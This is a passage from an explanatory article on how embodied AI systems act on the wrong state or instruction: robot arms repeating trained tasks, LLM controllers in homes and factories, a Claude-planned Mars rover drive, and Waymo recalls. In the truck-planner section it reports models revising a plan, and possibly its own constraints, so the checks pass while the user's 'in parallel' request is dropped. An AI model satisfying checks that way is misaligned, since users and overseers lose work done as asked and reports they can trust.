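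Fei and colleagues then changed the requested object and the goal together, for example from alphabet soup to butter. The success rate fell almost to zero. In all five published examples, the arm picked up the object from the original task. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* also describes models that fail to respond to changes in meaning but break down after trivial changes to the scene.

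### Three explanations for the same movement

When an arm told to take the bowl takes the cup instead, it may have failed to detect something in the scene, acted without using the instruction, or been unable to perform the new movement. Each cause needs a different fix and a different control experiment to test for it.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not see where the cup had moved | Give it the cup's true position as a separate input | The arm now goes to the cup |
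| The model ignored the instruction | Keep the scene and ask for the bowl, or delete the instruction | The arm still takes the cup |
| The arm cannot handle the bowl | Take the cup away and ask for the bowl | The arm reaches the bowl but cannot lift it |

The models do use their camera images. When Fei and colleagues replaced every image with a black one, success fell to nearly zero. Three models still completed 43% to 67% of tasks when only the outside camera was blacked out and the wrist camera still worked. However, most of these models have no separate list of object positions that a tester could correct, so it is hard to tell whether a model misjudged where a moved object was or located it correctly but still reached for its old position.

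The evidence that models ignore instructions is stronger. *When Vision Overrides Language* tests the arm on 50 new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes and records whether the arm does the new task or the one it was trained on.

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

This test is informative because it counts completions of the old task separately. An arm that cannot lift the new object would fail the new task but would not necessarily complete the old one. The instruction had some influence on π0.5. With a new instruction, its grasps were spread between the requested object and the old one, whereas with the old instruction or none, they clustered around the old one.

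In 15 of these tasks, the researchers also removed the object that the arm had learned to pick up. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so in at least 30% of trials it had the necessary skill but did not use it while the old object was present. The remaining failures differed between models. π0 touched the requested object in 92.7% of trials but finished the task in only 51.1%, which suggests it had trouble with the movement itself. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9% of trials, so in most trials it still failed to find or choose that object.

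A model can also fail to combine skills it has learned. Zhou and colleagues describe one that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. A lack of basic skill is therefore an unlikely cause.

### A physical arm

The benchmark paper also describes fine-tuning π0.5 for a real Franka arm. The training data included 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative, except for objects deliberately left out of the fine-tuning. The arm then ran ten trials per instruction.

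In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and the main task used the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup, the arm touched the correct one in only 20% and 30% of trials, respectively. Lifting any of the cups requires much the same movement, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failures, though the model may have had trouble with the words "left" and "right". In another scene, the arm had to pick up a cube that the model had not seen in fine-tuning. It succeeded in five of ten trials, and in four of the five failures it reverted to the trained task.

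Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, runs a second model that receives the images but no instruction. The difference between the two predicted movements shows what the instruction contributed, and the method exaggerates it:

*a* = *a*ᵥ + *ω*(*a*ₗ − *a*ᵥ)

Here *a*ᵥ is the movement predicted from the images alone, *a*ₗ is the movement predicted with the instruction, and *ω* is usually 1.5. Suppose the familiar cup is on the left and the requested bowl is on the right. The model predicts a movement of 10 centimetres left (−10) from the images alone, but only 2 centimetres left (−2) with the instruction. The result is −10 + 1.5 × (−2 − (−10)) = +2, so the arm moves 2 centimetres right, towards the bowl.

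On the real arm, guidance raised the rate of touching the correct object by 9.4 percentage points on average and the success rate by 17.2 points. In simulation, it cut the share of trials in which π0.5 did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, but raised success on the new task only from 13.2% to 21.7%. Preventing the old task can still be worthwhile when the robot fails at the new one, if doing the wrong task is more harmful than doing nothing. Guidance cannot give the model a skill it lacks. It also nearly doubled the memory needed and lengthened each prediction from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

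A few extra demonstrations helped at least as much. Across four alternative tasks on the real arm, the number of successes in 40 trials was:

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

This is encouraging for a factory with a short list of tasks, but less so for a home, where nobody can demonstrate every request in advance.

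### Newer policies

More varied training data helps mainly with the kinds of variation it contains. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 simulated runs with new camera views, lighting, clutter and wording, which raised its score on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score on tests with changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, though the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. The training runs did not vary the arm's starting position, and the score on tests that did rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

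Singh and Kanjilal generated about 133,000 simulated runs, with nearly every object in a new position, and used them to train a small model that receives a list of detected objects and their positions. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) instead trains a reasoning model to control the arm. Both models did much better than π0.5 when objects moved or the task changed, but worse when objects looked different or the wording changed.

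| Model | Positions swapped | Different task | Instruction reworded | Object's appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% (26% in the re-evaluation) | 96% | 96% |
| RageVLA | 59% | 52% | 93% | 72% |
| Reasoning model | 58% | 57% | 73% | 60% |

When the target moved 28 centimetres in one direction, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of trials, compared with 10.5% for π0.5, which had trained only on the original demonstrations. To test whether RageVLA used the list of positions, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled it and left the images unchanged. Success in the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The model was acting on the positions it received, so a wrong position from the detector can now misdirect the arm even when the image is correct. The detector recognises only LIBERO's objects, and the model has run only in simulation.

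*PREM* (2026) adds a memory to π0.5 and raises its success rate with moved objects from 25.7% to 43.1%. Most of the gain comes from the object group, where the success rate rose from 16.2% to 67.4%. The other three groups gained about 6 percentage points on average.

On the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 87.8% overall. It scored 96.2% with changed starting positions, where none of the ten models from 2025 had exceeded about 50%. The paper still lists new viewpoints and large rearrangements as unsolved. Another model, tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), scored 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO and 80.03% with the changes.

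*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that occur while the arm is working, such as the arm losing its grip on an object. It keeps every task's original goal, so a high score would show that an arm can cope with disturbances, but not that it would do a different task when asked.

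## Smart-home and factory controllers that act on the wrong state

A language model that runs a home or a production line may have no camera, whereas a robot arm that repeats an old task usually has the changed scene in view. Without a camera, the model's only information about a washing machine or a conveyor belt is the state that the device reports. If the model does not read that state, or reads it too early, it can send a command that would have been right in a different situation. Most of the failures below are therefore cases of context misalignment.

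### Acting without reading the state

*SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of letting a language model control devices. In the baseline, GPT-4.1 receives a goal, such as blinking an LED when the washing machine finishes. It then directly calls the devices' functions, some of which report a state while others change it. In the researchers' system, ordinary software checks each condition before it sends a command.

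The baseline sometimes acted on an "if … then" instruction without reading the state or event in the condition, even in some control runs where the event never occurred.

The model also confused status queries with commands, such as "getIsOnAC", which reports whether the air conditioner is on, and "turnOnAC", which switches it on. If the model sends the command instead of the query, it turns on an air conditioner that it should only have checked, while the reverse error leaves the air conditioner off when it should be on.

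One task had separate actions for coming home and leaving home, and the baseline ran actions for events that had not happened. For example, during a coming-home request it also ran the leaving-home actions, which could turn the lights off as the resident walked in.

The right label for these faults depends on what was in the model's context. If the model blinked the LED without checking the washing machine, the fault is context misalignment by omission, because the context lacked a decisive fact that one function call would have supplied. If the context already showed that the resident was arriving and the model ran the leaving-home actions anyway, it overgeneralised by treating a conditional rule as an unconditional order.

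### A check before each command

Ashfaq and colleagues propose a system in which a language model first turns an instruction into a logical rule. For example, an instruction to move a conveyor belt forward if a robot arm is holding an item becomes *holding item → belt forward*. The model then matches each half of the rule to a device function. The condition can match only functions that report a state, and the action can match only functions that change one, which makes it harder to confuse queries with commands.

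Ordinary code then decides whether to act. It reads the arm's sensor once and rejects the command if the arm is empty. If the arm is holding an item, a solver checks whether moving the belt is compatible with the sensor readings, the other rules in the specification and any safety constraints. For example, if another rule forbids moving the belt when there is an obstacle and a sensor detects one, the solver finds no consistent way to move the belt and the system does nothing. The system also does nothing if the language model produces a rule that the software cannot parse.

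### Results on eight tasks

The researchers tested both systems on eight simulated tasks from homes, greenhouses and factories, with ten runs for each part of a task. Accuracy measures whether the system carried out every required action at least once. A second score, similarity, also penalises extra actions and wrong order:

similarity = 1 − *D* / max(*n*ₑ, *n*ₐ)

Here *n*ₑ is the number of expected actions, *n*ₐ the number of actual ones, and *D* the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. When the doorbell rings, for example, the system should lower the speaker volume, notify the resident and restore the volume. If it only notifies the resident, two of three actions are missing and the similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 33%.

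| Task | Baseline accuracy | Baseline similarity | Accuracy with check | Similarity with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights that follow room occupancy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Air conditioning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot workflow | 80% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Greenhouse | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Washing machine | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Doorbell | 17% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
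| Alarm | 25% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Coming and leaving home | 80% | 17% | 100% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the baseline carried out most of the required actions, but it also took actions that weren't required and got the order wrong. Accuracy alone is therefore misleading, because switching a light on counts as correct even if the model then switches it off again.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the check. The baseline was limited to three rounds of function calls, which may explain some of its missing actions, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. Newer models do better but are still weak at conditional rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 85.2% of the 1,100 simulated household tasks in *SMH-Bench* (2026), but only 64.0% of those that involved setting up an automation. GPT-5.4 completed 79.6% and 49.3%, respectively.

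The perfect scores also provide little evidence about the solver, because the list of safety constraints was empty and no task made two rules conflict. The system also skips the solver whenever one rule triggers several actions, as in the coming-home task. The gains therefore came from translating the instruction, matching it to functions and testing the condition, but the experiment did not separate their effects. If the model translates an instruction into the wrong rule, the software will enforce that rule.

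### What happens after the check

The system does not check the result of a command after sending it, so it would not detect a belt motor that failed to start. It also does not refresh its sensor readings between the actions of a single rule. Suppose a rule locks the door, switches off the lights and turns down the heating when a resident leaves. If the resident comes back after the door locks, the lights still go off.

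The delay is longer when a model schedules a command in advance. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, tested 18 language-model agents on 600 simulated household requests and found scheduling the hardest. One request is to turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes. The agent reads the remaining time and schedules the lights to go off when the cycle should end. If someone then pauses the dishwasher, the lights go off too early. The simulator confirms only that it has stored the schedule, and the agent receives no error message if a command later fails. This design is meant to reflect real smart-home platforms, where states can change before a scheduled command runs.

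### A command that expires on the way

In a factory, such a delay can injure someone. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an assembly station where a language-model planner decides to restart a conveyor. The command is valid if the line is in "run" mode and the robot's gripper is open. The times in this example are invented:

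| Time | Event | Actual line mode | Is it right to start the conveyor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The planner decides to restart the conveyor | Run | Yes |
| 2,000 ms | An operator confirms, and software checks the command against a stored copy of the line's state | Run | Yes |
| 2,008 ms | Another operator pauses the line to clear a jam | Paused | No |
| 2,015 ms | The command reaches the controller, which starts the conveyor | Paused | No |

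The planner's decision was correct, and so was the check at 2,000 milliseconds. The context stopped matching the world only afterwards. In a physical system, an investigator therefore has to compare the two both when the decision is made and when the command takes effect.

D'Agati and colleagues' remedy is to make each command carry its own assumptions. Along with "restart the conveyor", the planner sends the time of its decision, how long the decision stays valid, and the conditions it relies on. Just before release, software rechecks four things:

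- The command has not passed its deadline.
- The planner's conditions still hold, so the line is in "run" mode and the gripper is open.
- Any conditions that the plant's operator requires for this type of command hold too.
- The relevant state has not changed since the first check, even if it has changed back.

The last test uses a version number that increases with every change. If an operator pauses and resumes the line, the mode is "run" again, but the version has risen from, say, 41 to 43, so the software refuses the restart. Whether it should is a policy choice, because someone may have moved a part during the pause, or the pause may have been irrelevant.

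Stop commands skip all these checks, because old information is never a reason to withhold a stop. A stop also cancels any restart command issued before it. In tests, this rule reduced the number of restarts sent after the stop from 238 of 330 to zero.

### Where the last check has to run

Checking a command just before release is not enough if the software checks it against a stored copy of the line's state. In the example, the copy still read "run" at the time of the check. D'Agati and colleagues tested having the controller that owns the line's state make the last check, in the same 10-millisecond cycle in which it starts the conveyor. They sent prepared commands to an emulated controller and injected pauses shortly afterwards. In every row of the table, the command had first been rechecked against the copy.

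| What the controller does | Started the conveyor on a paused line | Started it after a pause that had ended |
|---|---|---|
| Executes whatever arrives | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Checks that the line is in "run" mode | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Checks the version of the line's state | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The researchers timed the pauses to fall close to the check, so the 567 failures are not an accident rate. The length of the unprotected interval, in which at least half of the pauses escaped the check, is more informative. It ran from 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command was sent when all the components were on one server with a simulated network, from 20 to 40 milliseconds on a local wireless network, and from 160 to at least 200 milliseconds, the longest delay tested, on a long-distance connection.

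The zeros follow from the design, since a controller that checks its own state while acting cannot miss a change. They confirm that the software works as intended. A second experiment, with open-source controller software, showed the same pattern. About one in six unchecked commands acted on a paused line, and no command did when either check was used. No test involved a physical conveyor.

A strict check can also block valid commands. If one version number covers the whole plant, a change in any sensor reading invalidates every waiting command. With 100 unrelated updates a second, this blocked 64% of valid commands, while a version number covering only the values that the command reads blocked none.

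That narrower version failed in another test, where the command required a pressure to stay below a threshold. The pressure never crossed the threshold, but its value kept changing, and 37% of valid commands were lost. Increasing the version only when the condition switched between true and false blocked no valid commands.

The checks also cover only the conditions someone has written down. When the sender left out the condition about the line's mode, the software released every restart after a pause, unless the operator had made that condition mandatory. The controller's own record can also be wrong. If a worker reaches into the conveyor without pressing pause, the mode is still "run" and every check passes. D'Agati and colleagues leave this hazard to separate safety equipment.

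The longer a command waits, the more likely it is to be outdated when it is carried out. In one workshop's production log, fewer than 1% of decisions became outdated within a minute if they were made at random times while a machine was idle, but 14% did if they were made just as a machine became idle. Within an hour, between 5% and 43% became outdated, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. The final check is therefore more important for a command that waits for a slow model or human approval than for one sent immediately.

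### Estimating how long an approval lasts

Some quantities drift rather than switch, and for these it is possible to estimate in advance when an approval will expire. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied systems in which a language model approves or rejects each action. They divide the current distance from the safety limit by the recent rate of change:

time left ≈ distance from the limit / average recent change per step

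One test system is a sensor network that may lose at most 10% of its data packets. If it is losing 6%, and the loss has been changing by 1 percentage point per step, the approval should last about four steps. If the model takes eight steps to answer, the software uses a safe fallback instead. If the loss had been changing by only 0.25 points per step, the estimate would be 16 steps and the action could go ahead.

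In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals had expired after eight steps. With the estimate, the range fell to 0–1.8%. A reference program issued the approvals, so the figures measure the effect of delay without the language model's own mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from blocking more actions, including good ones.

The estimate would not have helped at the conveyor, because there is no measurable distance between "run" and "paused", and nothing in the line's recent history predicts that an operator is about to press the button. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden change can happen too fast for their estimate to account for. Their method suits temperatures, loads and other quantities that change gradually, so version checks are the better choice for switches and modes.

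### Two trucks that took turns

A plan can also pass every check on the machine's state and still not do what the user asked. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built for groups of machines. In the paper's main example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least 1 metre apart. A robot arm then unloads them.

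A language model writes both a plan and a set of formal constraints. One program looks for contradictions between the two, and another tries to compute actual movements. If either fails, the model receives a report and revises its work. In the example this took several rounds:

1. The first plan had the arm unloading while the trucks were still driving. This contradicted the constraint that a truck must arrive before the arm unloads it.
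2. The second plan sent the trucks along straight routes that crossed, and they reached the crossing at the same moment.
3. The third plan gave one truck a detour of about 37 metres, which takes 37 seconds at 1 metre per second.
4. The fourth plan gave both trucks 20-metre routes that kept them about 7 metres apart.

After a collision report, the models sometimes revised the plan so that the trucks drove one after the other, even though the user had asked for them to move in parallel. This removed the collision and the software found a feasible movement, so it reported no failure. Dai and colleagues still count these plans as failures.

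In the example, the deadline should have exposed the change, because two straight drives, one after the other, take about 28 seconds. A mission without a deadline lacks this protection. The words "in parallel" affect the check only if a formal constraint represents them. The same model writes the constraints and can revise them along with the plan. A safer design might lock the constraints before any repair begins and require a person to approve later changes.

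The trucks' sensors were not at fault, and the instruction was in the model's context throughout, so this is not context misalignment. The model may have overgeneralised by applying the usual remedy of taking turns where the instruction ruled it out. One could test this by deleting "in parallel" from the instruction and seeing whether the revised plan changes.

The researchers ran 28 missions in seven settings, five times each. With GPT-5, the software found a feasible movement in 91.4% of the 140 runs, but only 87.9% also fulfilled the original instruction. The five runs that account for the difference all came from a household setting and an earthquake rescue. GPT-5's two rates were equal in the truck setting, so the plans that made the trucks take turns must have come from other models or other versions of the planner.

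The reports that led to this mistake also raised the success rate. It was 54.3% when the planner stopped at the first failed attempt to compute movements, 63.6% when the model was told only that an error had occurred, and 87.9% when it received detailed reports. But the reports describe what went wrong physically, so they push the model towards plans that are physically sound. Checking the result against the user's words took scripts and manual inspection. The cognition envelope for search drones serves a similar purpose by testing whether a flyable plan makes sense for the search.

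### Model error as a disturbance

Control engineers have long dealt with late, lost and inaccurate signals. Du and Chan apply the same methods to language models that adjust a controller's settings. They treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and the limited set of values available in text as rounding. Hallucination corresponds to a corrupted measurement that the system accepts. It is harder to handle than a lost message because the controller cannot detect the error.

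Even a lost message can cause context misalignment, because the controller keeps the previous setting when a call to the model fails. Suppose a model adjusts a greenhouse's vents every few minutes, and calls to it start failing at dawn. The controller holds the vents at their dawn position, which was correct when the model chose it but becomes less suitable as the sun heats the building.

The guarantee that engineers would like is called input-to-state stability:

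‖*x*(*t*)‖ ≤ *β*(‖*x*(0)‖, *t*) + *γ*(sup ‖*d*‖)

Here *x* is the system's distance from its desired state and *d* is the disturbance, which includes the model's error. The first term depends on the starting distance and fades with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far. Suppose a heating controller halves the temperature error at each step, and bad settings from the model then add at most 1 °C. If the room starts 8 °C from its target, the error is at most 5 °C after one step and 3.5 °C after two, and this limit gradually approaches 2 °C.

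This works only if the model's error has a known limit, and Du and Chan find that no current method reliably supplies one. Their framework also allows the weaker assumption that large errors are improbable, but a model that adjusts a setting once a minute and exceeds the limit in 1% of cases would still exceed it about 14 times a day.

Researchers have done little to analyse how stability changes when a model switches a machine between operating modes, as the conveyor planner does. Methods that prove properties of small neural networks do not scale to language models. Du and Chan also report that systems that check a plan and ask the model to try again often run out of attempts. The truck planner ran out in 12 of 140 runs with GPT-5, a modest rate, but its developers built the test settings themselves. No existing benchmark measures whether a physical system stays stable when the model that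 sets its targets makes mistakes.

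## A Mars rover drive planned by a vision-language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars planned by Claude, a vision-language model made by Anthropic. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operates the rover, set up the planning process and reviewed the results. They had time to examine each plan before sending it because rocks on Mars stay where they are, whereas a command to a conveyor can become outdated within milliseconds.

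The rover covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a rounded total of about 400 metres.

Perseverance's onboard software, AutoNav, had already been steering the rover around obstacles for years. It finds a route between waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. People had always chosen the waypoints until the two demonstrations in December 2025, when Claude chose most of them.

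### From orbital images to waypoints

Engineers gave Claude slope data from digital elevation models and images from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars. They also gave it data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path.

The model built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that engineers had developed for earlier Mars rovers. NASA's description of the 10 December route map lists seven waypoints, or about one every 35 metres, so not every segment ended in a waypoint. Human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

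The map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the rover's drivers planned a short first stretch of that route themselves, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead. JPL's description of a route created "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong.

### Simulation and human review

Before transmitting the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables (data a spacecraft reports about its own state). JPL says this was to ensure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

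A simulation can predict that a wheel will sink into sand only if its terrain model includes the sand, so the number of variables is not a count of terrain hazards. Neither account specifies which terrain data the digital twin used. If it used the same orbital data as Claude, it would have repeated any gaps in that data. Claude's criticism of its own work had the same weakness because it relied on the same images.

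When the rover's human drivers reviewed the plans, they could compare them with photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen.

### The corridor between the ripples

Anthropic reports that the reviewers made only minor changes and describes one, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had, presumably into shorter segments to control the rover's path more closely. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier one, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

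Claude probably knew there were ripples in the area, since sand ripples were among the features it identified in orbital images, but it could not have known exactly where they ended. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) gives the resolution of HiRISE images as 25 centimetres at best. If the edge of the ripples is uncertain by two pixels on each side of a 4-metre corridor, the usable width is uncertain by a metre, which matters for a rover the size of a car.

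This is context misalignment without any reported hallucination. Claude's route may have been good given the orbital images, but those images lacked a detail that changed the drivers' decision. Ground photographs provided the independent evidence needed to find the missing detail.

The label depends on the drivers' judgement that the change was worth making. The rover never drove the unrevised route, so nobody knows whether it would have had difficulty there. Overgeneralisation is also possible, if Claude applied its usual ten-metre segments to a corridor that visibly needed shorter ones. Giving Claude the ground-level images and asking it to plan again would help to distinguish the two explanations. If it then split the route as the drivers did, the missing images would be the likely cause.

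JPL seems to contradict this explanation, because it says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. JPL may mean the orbital data that planners use for distant ground. Anthropic has an interest in blaming a correction on missing images rather than on its model. But its account is more specific, and NASA's map shows that the drivers used the rover's own images for part of the second drive.

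Ground-level images would not have filled every gap. In 2023, some of the rover's wheels stalled against rocks that Verma and colleagues compare to icebergs, because only a small part was visible and the rest was held firmly underground. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that human planners misjudged a hillside a year later. They expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate and the ground looked like terrain that rovers had crossed before, but the soil was much looser and many drives stopped early. The planners then sent the rover towards the northern side of the hill, where exposed rocks suggested better grip. Reviewers with the same experience could easily approve a similar mistake by Claude.

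### What the rover could still correct

During a drive, AutoNav uses pairs of camera images to build a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover on 10 December comparing several possible paths from moment to moment. If Claude had placed a waypoint behind a boulder too small to see from orbit, AutoNav could have steered around the boulder. If AutoNav had found no safe path, the rover would have stopped.

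This gives more protection in some drive modes than in others. Maimone and colleagues list the distance driven in each mode up to 11 December 2025, the day after the second drive.

| Mode | What the rover does about an obstacle | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around it | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Stops before it | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth regardless | 23.4% |

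JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) gives a higher figure, with AutoNav evaluating the terrain over more than 90% of the distance. The figures differ because the rover can map the ground in unguarded mode without acting on the map. A bad waypoint is more dangerous in that mode because the rover would not steer around an unexpected rock.

Even in its most autonomous mode, AutoNav could not have replaced Claude's route with a very different one, because it does not plan far ahead and may choose paths only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. If a whole zone had been unsuitable, AutoNav could only have stopped.

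AutoNav also judges the shape of terrain better than its grip. Loose sand can be smooth and gently sloping, so it looks safe on a height map. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes this limit and trains a model on images and slip estimates from about 500 Martian days of the rover's driving. The tests so far used a similar rover on Earth.

Slip is the share of a rover's expected movement that is lost when its wheels turn. On Mars, the rover detects slip by comparing how far its wheels should have carried it with how far its camera images show it has moved. At one sandy site, slip exceeded 94%, so ten metres of wheel movement carried the rover less than 60 centimetres. The rover stops when slip passes a set limit, but by then its wheels are already in the sand. At the ripple corridor, the human review could prevent slip that this check would have detected only after it began.

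### What the extra time allows

The drive on 10 December covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. A car at 12 metres per second covers that distance in about 20 seconds. People had seven waypoints to check for the rover's drive. A driving model that replans every tenth of a second would produce 90,000 plans in two and a half hours, and nobody could review each one before the car acted on it.

The rover can also stop and wait if it cannot find a path. It may lose the rest of the day's driving, but it does not obstruct traffic as a stopped car would.

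Planners can also change the checks between drives. In late 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that the software measuring its movement from camera images repeatedly failed. The first two drives there ended early. For the third, the planners switched off the automatic stop and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They accepted the risk because the ground was firm and the rover's design allows it to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress. A car's software has to handle such a failure with the rules it already has.

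The extra hours helped the drivers correct the route only because the ripples stayed still and the drivers had better images of them than Claude did.

The rover's estimate of its own position can drift during a drive. If the estimate is wrong, the rover will miss a waypoint even if the waypoint is in the right place on the orbital map. In February 2026, after the two demonstrations, Perseverance matched its own camera images to an orbital map and corrected its position estimate. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so the software runs the calculation more than once and accepts a result only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. This catches random memory errors, but not a mistake in the map that both runs use.

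People on Earth cannot intervene during a drive, so the review before transmission has to be thorough. In December 2025, a radio signal took about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Even with a continuous connection, a warning from Earth would have arrived at least 40 minutes after the rover photographed a hazard. At its average speed on 10 December, the rover would have driven about 65 metres by then.

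That review also takes up time that the model is meant to save. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that Claude could halve route-planning time, and Anthropic expects this to allow more drives. It does not give the number of hours or say whether the estimate includes the review. If the same people approve more drives, they will have less time for each. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members left the robotic operations team, which includes the rover planners, between September 2024 and December 2025, and that JPL could replace only 40% of the lost staff because of budget cuts. The losses make automated planning more attractive but also leave fewer people to check the plans.

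### The evidence from two drives

The demonstrations show that a vision-language model can produce a route that experts accept after minor changes and a rover can then drive. NASA similarly says they show that generative AI could be incorporated into route planning.

The two successful drives provide little evidence of how often such routes would fail. A planning process that failed on half of all drives would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. The drives also covered only 456 metres, about 1% of the 45.22 kilometres that Perseverance had driven by 11 October 2026. Failures can be concentrated in a small area. Measuring movement from images succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, but the featureless 75-metre stretch accounted for 42% of all the failures up to December 2025. Two successful drives in one region are therefore weak evidence about looser or steeper ground.

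The drives also tested the model, simulation, reviewers and AutoNav together, so their success cannot be credited to Claude alone. On the map for 10 December, the rover's actual track closely follows the planned one, which suggests that AutoNav did not need to make large detours, although the keep-in zones would have prevented some anyway. The accounts do not compare Claude's route with a human planner's, so it is unclear whether a human's route would have needed fewer changes.

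No error or revision rate appears to have been published. Anthropic reported "only minor changes" without saying how many there were or what share of the waypoints they affected. The technical paper by Maimone and colleagues covers the period of both drives but does not discuss Claude's part in them. No third AI-planned drive seems to have been announced. *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026), published in August, describes only the two demonstrations, and JPL's October account of the distance record credits AutoNav without mentioning any later routes planned by a language model.

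JPL could produce useful figures without driving the rover. Claude could plan routes for past drives from the data available before each one, and reviewers could judge them alongside human plans without knowing which were Claude's. For every change they made, reviewers would record whether Claude had invented a feature, ignored one in its images or lacked the image that showed it. The rover's records of slip and obstacles would provide some independent evidence about the ground where the proposed route overlapped with the one it drove.

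## Robotaxi incidents and what they can be traced to

Robotaxis carry passengers on public roads without a driver, and nobody reviews each manoeuvre in advance as JPL's engineers did for the Mars rover. Since 2025, some have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes. Waymo, the leading US operator, uses a vision-language model in its driving system but does not mention the model in its recall filings on school buses, floods and construction zones.

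### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large driving model in which two components process sensor data. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) for fast reactions. The other, the "Driving VLM", interprets camera images of rare situations. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, and the VLM can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

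According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so they provide "hints" instead of steering the car. The post's example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

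The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it and gives the onboard system a similar structure. A small VLM therefore probably runs in each car, but neither post specifies how often it runs or how much influence its hints have. Imitation also makes mistakes harder to trace, because a smaller model can learn a mistake caused by the large model's VLM and repeat it on the road without any new VLM error.

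Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla's system as camera-only and end-to-end, meaning that a neural network takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. This description does not establish whether the network includes a language model. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues that pure end-to-end systems do not meet Waymo's safety standard and that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and the remark about hallucination concerns AI models in general, not any of the incidents below.

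### School buses

US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. The most detailed explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

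The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved on.

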